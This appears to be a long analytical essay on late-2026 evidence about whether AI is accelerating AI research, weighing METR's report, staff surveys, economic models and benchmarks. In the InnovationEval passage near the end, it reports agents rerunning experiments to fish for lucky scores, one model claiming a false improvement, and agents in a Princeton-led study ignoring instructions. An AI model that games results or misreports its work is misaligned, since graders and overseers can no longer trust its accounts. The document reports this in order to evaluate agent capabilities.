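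Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true gain at around 1.6x. The AI Futures Project told Todd it had a similar estimate. That group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which automated research quickly leads to superhuman AI, so even forecasters who expected very fast progress thought the staff's figure was much too high.

According to the newsletter thezvi, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in overall AI progress in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected much acceleration either.

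Greenblatt's forecast now looks too low, but perhaps by less than a comparison with METR's 2x suggests. METR's estimate describes October and includes causes other than AI. If the speedup from AI alone rose steadily from 1.1x in January to 1.7x in October, it would average 1.4x over those months, only a little above Greenblatt's range. METR also said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was 1.3x.

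Ramez Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, estimated in September that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. One of his reasons, according to Noah Smith’s *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), was that progress showed no sign yet of speeding up. That was a reasonable reading of the industry-wide public scores. By November, Naam accepted that Anthropic had accelerated, though he attributed much of this to the company catching up with its rivals.

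Anthropic had given some hints before METR published. Its autumn system cards mentioned accelerations of at least 1.5x and then about 1.7x, and thezvi, which had followed them, changed its forecasts only slightly in November. A few days before METR's report, Anthropic also amended its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes the filing's warning that Anthropic "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic acceleration.

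In the filing, the company warned that it might be close to the threshold. This was more informative than the finding in October's system card that Claude Haiku 5.5 had not reached it. Companies have a legal reason to mention every serious risk in such a document, so the warning alone was not proof, but it was consistent with METR's estimate.

### Did outsiders discount the surveys too much?

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) calls METR's report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. She thinks the report, taken at face value, points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers, including the *AI 2027* team, had projected.

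Cotra's argument starts from the fact that researchers control only part of what improves models. Suppose a lab used to gain ten points a year, five from better methods and five from more training compute. To double its yearly gain to 20 while compute still adds five, the lab needs 15 points from methods, three times as many as before. Cotra uses a range of 2x to 3x for this step.

Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, the required gain in labour is the square of the gain in methods, so a 2x to 3x gain in methods requires a 4x to 9x gain in labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra guesses that AI now has to make Anthropic's researchers about 10 times as fast to keep the overall pace at 2x.

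Her model can also be run in reverse to show what each estimate of researchers' productivity implied. The table assumes that methods and training compute contributed equally in the past, and it does not account for ideas becoming harder to find.

| Estimate of how much AI speeds up researchers | New methods | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, after Mythos Preview: 1.6x | 1.3x | 1.1x |
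| Anthropic staff, on Mythos Preview: 4x | 2.0x | 1.5x |
| Anthropic staff, October: 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x |

On these assumptions, the October poll that METR considered very weak evidence gives almost the same result as METR's main estimate. The match may be luck, since the result depends heavily on the model. For example, if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, tripling the pace of new methods would take a 5.2x gain in labour instead of 9x. Anthropic thought in the spring that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly 10 times the gain it observed, or up to 40x. By that standard, even the October poll implies much less than a doubling.

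The match does suggest that outsiders may have discounted the surveys too heavily. They had been sceptical for some time. The Opus 4.5 system card reported a median gain of 2x among heavy users. In a forum post about the card, wunan argued that the numbers, taken at face value, meant progress had outpaced even the most aggressive scenarios, but suspected they were inflated. A commenter replied, "I basically just don't believe it."

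Readers had good reason to doubt the surveys, so the results had little effect on their forecasts. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog suggested that Redwood or AI Futures write the questions for labs to ask their staff. Sceptics would then have fewer objections to the wording, though labs would still have to run the survey and staff would still be bad at judging their own speed.

Figures on output can be easier to believe, but they also need assumptions. Kwa's July estimate, for example, was based on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's contributors merged each day. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could only double their code output, because the other work would fill their day. An eightfold rise therefore implies that AI also sped up the other work,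 or that the extra code needs less of it.

Readers of Kwa's post raised the second possibility. One said they could test more product ideas in code at lower cost, but found good ones about as often as before. Anthropic's figure was specific enough for outsiders to debate this question, but they would need more information to settle it.

### Naam's case that benchmarks overstate real work

OpenAI's September report gave outsiders figures they had lacked, showing month by month how often agents finished the varied tasks that researchers gave them. Gary Marcus had complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the claims for Mythos used a 50% success rate, which he called a low bar, and that there were no data at 95% or 99%. OpenAI's report didn't include data at those levels either. But its varied tasks bear on his other suspicion, that the methods behind Mythos worked best in fields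 such as coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers.

Naam used these data, and Google's similar chart, to test forecasts based on benchmarks. He compared his 80% horizons, 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, with the horizons predicted from the models' benchmark scores, assuming that five ECI points correspond to a doubling of the horizon. The predictions were about 8.8 hours for OpenAI, which was 33 times too long, and about 6.2 hours for Google, which was 41 times too long. Without Naam's allowance for unclear requests and faulty tools, the gap at OpenAI would be wider.

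Part of the gap may arise because METR and OpenAI are estimating the time different people would take. METR's task lengths are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert in the field might be up to 10 times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the code well, a task that METR would count as ten hours might count as one. Naam acknowledges this and replies that the gaps are much larger than tenfold. But a full tenfold difference in speed would leave gaps of only about threefold and fourfold.

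The benchmark side of the comparison is also partly extrapolated. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam discusses is four hours, for Mythos Preview. That is 15 times as long as 16 minutes, a large gap but less than half the 33-fold one. The OpenAI side is uncertain too, because 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks for which the company published success rates in November.

How much the gap matters depends on how quickly agents improve. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so agents will close it in 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. At the 19-month doubling time implied by OpenAI's success rates for March and October, closing the gap would take about eight years. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so he expects the gap to widen.

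### The same months in different data

Naam calculates that the original *AI 2027* scenario puts the length of real tasks agents can do more than 100 times too high. Looking at the same autumn, thezvi puts progress several months ahead of that scenario. These claims are compatible because Naam is describing tasks that agents finish alone, while thezvi is describing the speed of research. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. An agent that often fails on half-hour tasks can still make a researcher much faster if its failures are easy to spot and waste little time.

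| Forecaster | Conclusion | Main data |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | Agents are far less capable at real work than benchmarks suggest | OpenAI's and Google's success rates |
| thezvi | Fully automated self-improvement may be less than a year away on a naive extrapolation | METR's assessment and Anthropic's system cards |
| Cotra | The speed-up could compound very quickly | METR's assessment and a simple economic model |
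| Todd | Research at Anthropic is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of 2027 | Anthropic's index of the work Claude leads |

Todd's forecast, which thezvi quotes, is close to a straight-line extrapolation from Anthropic's two published figures. The forecast could easily be too early if progress slows as Claude reaches the hardest work.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reaches a similar conclusion from evidence outside the labs' scoreboards. Noah Smith quotes his argument that AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Patel thinks AI research is similar, because people can check the results and give models thousands of rounds of practice. The comparison is plausible for tasks such as speeding up a program, but checking whether a new training method works at full scale takes a lot of computing power, while a computer can check many proofs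 with little.

### Did AI or spending cause the acceleration?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano agree that AI progress has sped up, but they argue that labs are paying more for each unit of progress. According to Noah Smith, they find diminishing returns to research spending and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Naam says their analysis appears to attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs. The analysis does not establish how much of the gain came from AI.

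Suppose a lab spends $1 billion on research and gains 10 ECI points, then spends $3 billion the next year and gains 20. Its pace has doubled, and its cost per point has risen from $100 million to $150 million. The extra spending may explain all the extra progress. Or the lab may have gained only 14 points without AI agents, with the agents adding the other six. Both explanations fit the totals, so an outsider who knows only spending and scores can't tell which is right.

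The two causes also overlap. At OpenAI, the median researcher's agents would cost $2,400 a day at the prices customers pay. If a lab's research budget includes the cost of running its agents, AI made possible some of the progress that an economist attributes to spending.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause at Anthropic. Even if METR is correct, Imas and Garicano could still be right about spending, because a research budget also covers staff, data and computing power for experiments.

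Other sceptics responded to METR in similar ways. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI, mentions David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. It describes the objections that the redactions left METR's public case not rigorous enough and that Anthropic's spending on computing power seems to be growing even faster than its models' capabilities. Overcoming Bias' *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists several more proposed explanations. The table shows what outsiders would need to test the main ones.

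| Explanation | Evidence that would test it | Evidence available in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes researchers faster | Similar projects with and without agents | Staff polls; METR's rough estimate that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration |
| A single jump | Scores for several later models | METR's trend, which includes Anthropic's internal models |
| Models improved mainly on the tests | New tests that the lab could not prepare for | Independent tests of released models |
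| A shift of training compute to reinforcement learning | Compute for each stage of training | METR's conclusion about training compute, without the figures |
| Higher research spending | Separate yearly figures for staff, experiments and agents | Imas and Garicano's comparison of spending with progress |

The evidence is best against a single jump, though it relies on Anthropic's own scores for its internal models.

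Economists who try to predict whether faster research will keep speeding itself up also lack data. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Wu (2026) describes AI progress as a set of feedback loops. The strength of each loop is the product of the effects along it. Suppose a 1% improvement in models raises research output by 0.8%, and 1% more research output improves models by 0.5%. The initial 1% then leads to a further gain of only 0.4%, the next gain is smaller still, and the effect dies out. Wu roughly estimates that the real loops are still too weak to sustain themselves but appear to be getting stronger.

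In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating with a fixed amount of computing power and human labour. In his model, this requires AI both to take over more research tasks and to produce more research from each unit of computing power, and neither can make up for the other. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of his simulations, which used a range of plausible values.

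The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's model. Anthropic gave METR historical data on that rate but didn't let it publish the details. Wu includes a wish list of measurements that labs could feasibly share. Publishing a yearly range for efficiency gains would probably help forecasters more than publishing another count of agents or lines of code, and it would reveal much less to competitors than describing the methods.

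### Tests that need no data from the labs

Some sceptics look for the effects of AI in the wider economy. Overcoming Bias points out that total pay for software engineers has not noticeably risen, although one would expect it to if AI made them much more productive. That expectation depends on companies buying a lot more software when it becomes cheaper. If they don't, total pay could stay the same or fall. Total pay is also weak evidence about Anthropic or OpenAI, because their researchers are a tiny share of all programmers.

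Direct tests of research ability are more relevant. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whether an agent can make a discovery comparable to one in a recent paper it has never seen. The unseen paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each, cut off their internet access and asked them to improve on a strong existing method.

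Only GPT-5.6 Sol managed any improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But its method made training much slower, and it had repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance. After Epoch AI corrected for both, 15% of the gain remained. Fable 5's method did not help, although the model claimed an improvement after similar reruns, which it described in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

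Newer models had probably seen the paper in training, but they still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 didn't match the paper even when Epoch AI gave it the text. The models therefore had difficulty carrying out a known idea, not just thinking of a new one.

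These results are good evidence that agents can't yet replace a lab's researchers. They don't contradict METR's estimate, because researchers who choose the ideas and check the results can benefit from agents that would fail alone. InnovationEval covers only one discovery, and the models it tested were older than Anthropic's internal models in October. Owen and Bye also think that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

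The misleading write-ups matter for the labs' own figures because both OpenAI and Anthropic rely on AI to judge what agents did. If agents inflate their results at work as they did in this test, a grader that relies on their accounts will count too many successes. Epoch AI's researchers found the problem only by checking each result.

The Princeton-led study in AI as Normal Technology gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers, and the researchers who wrote those papers rejected the agents' attempts. This method, which the team calls a "shadow evaluation", tests judgement more than technical skill. Agents can't find the answers online, and the reviewers have already spent months on the same question. The team also spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs to look for the reasons the agents failed.

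The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed direction. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as how long to spend exploring ideas and how long the paper could be. The team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become stuck on their early conclusions. A reader suggested that some of the failures may have come from the software that managed the agents' time and budget, in which case a lab with better software might get better results from the same model.

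The study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they acknowledge that this could influence their work. They recruited colleagues with other views and want to include outright opponents in future studies. But two rejected papers can't show how often agents help with the thousands of smaller, better-defined tasks that Anthropic and OpenAI report on. A lab could learn more about this by giving agents questions its own researchers had just answered and having outside evaluators compare the results.
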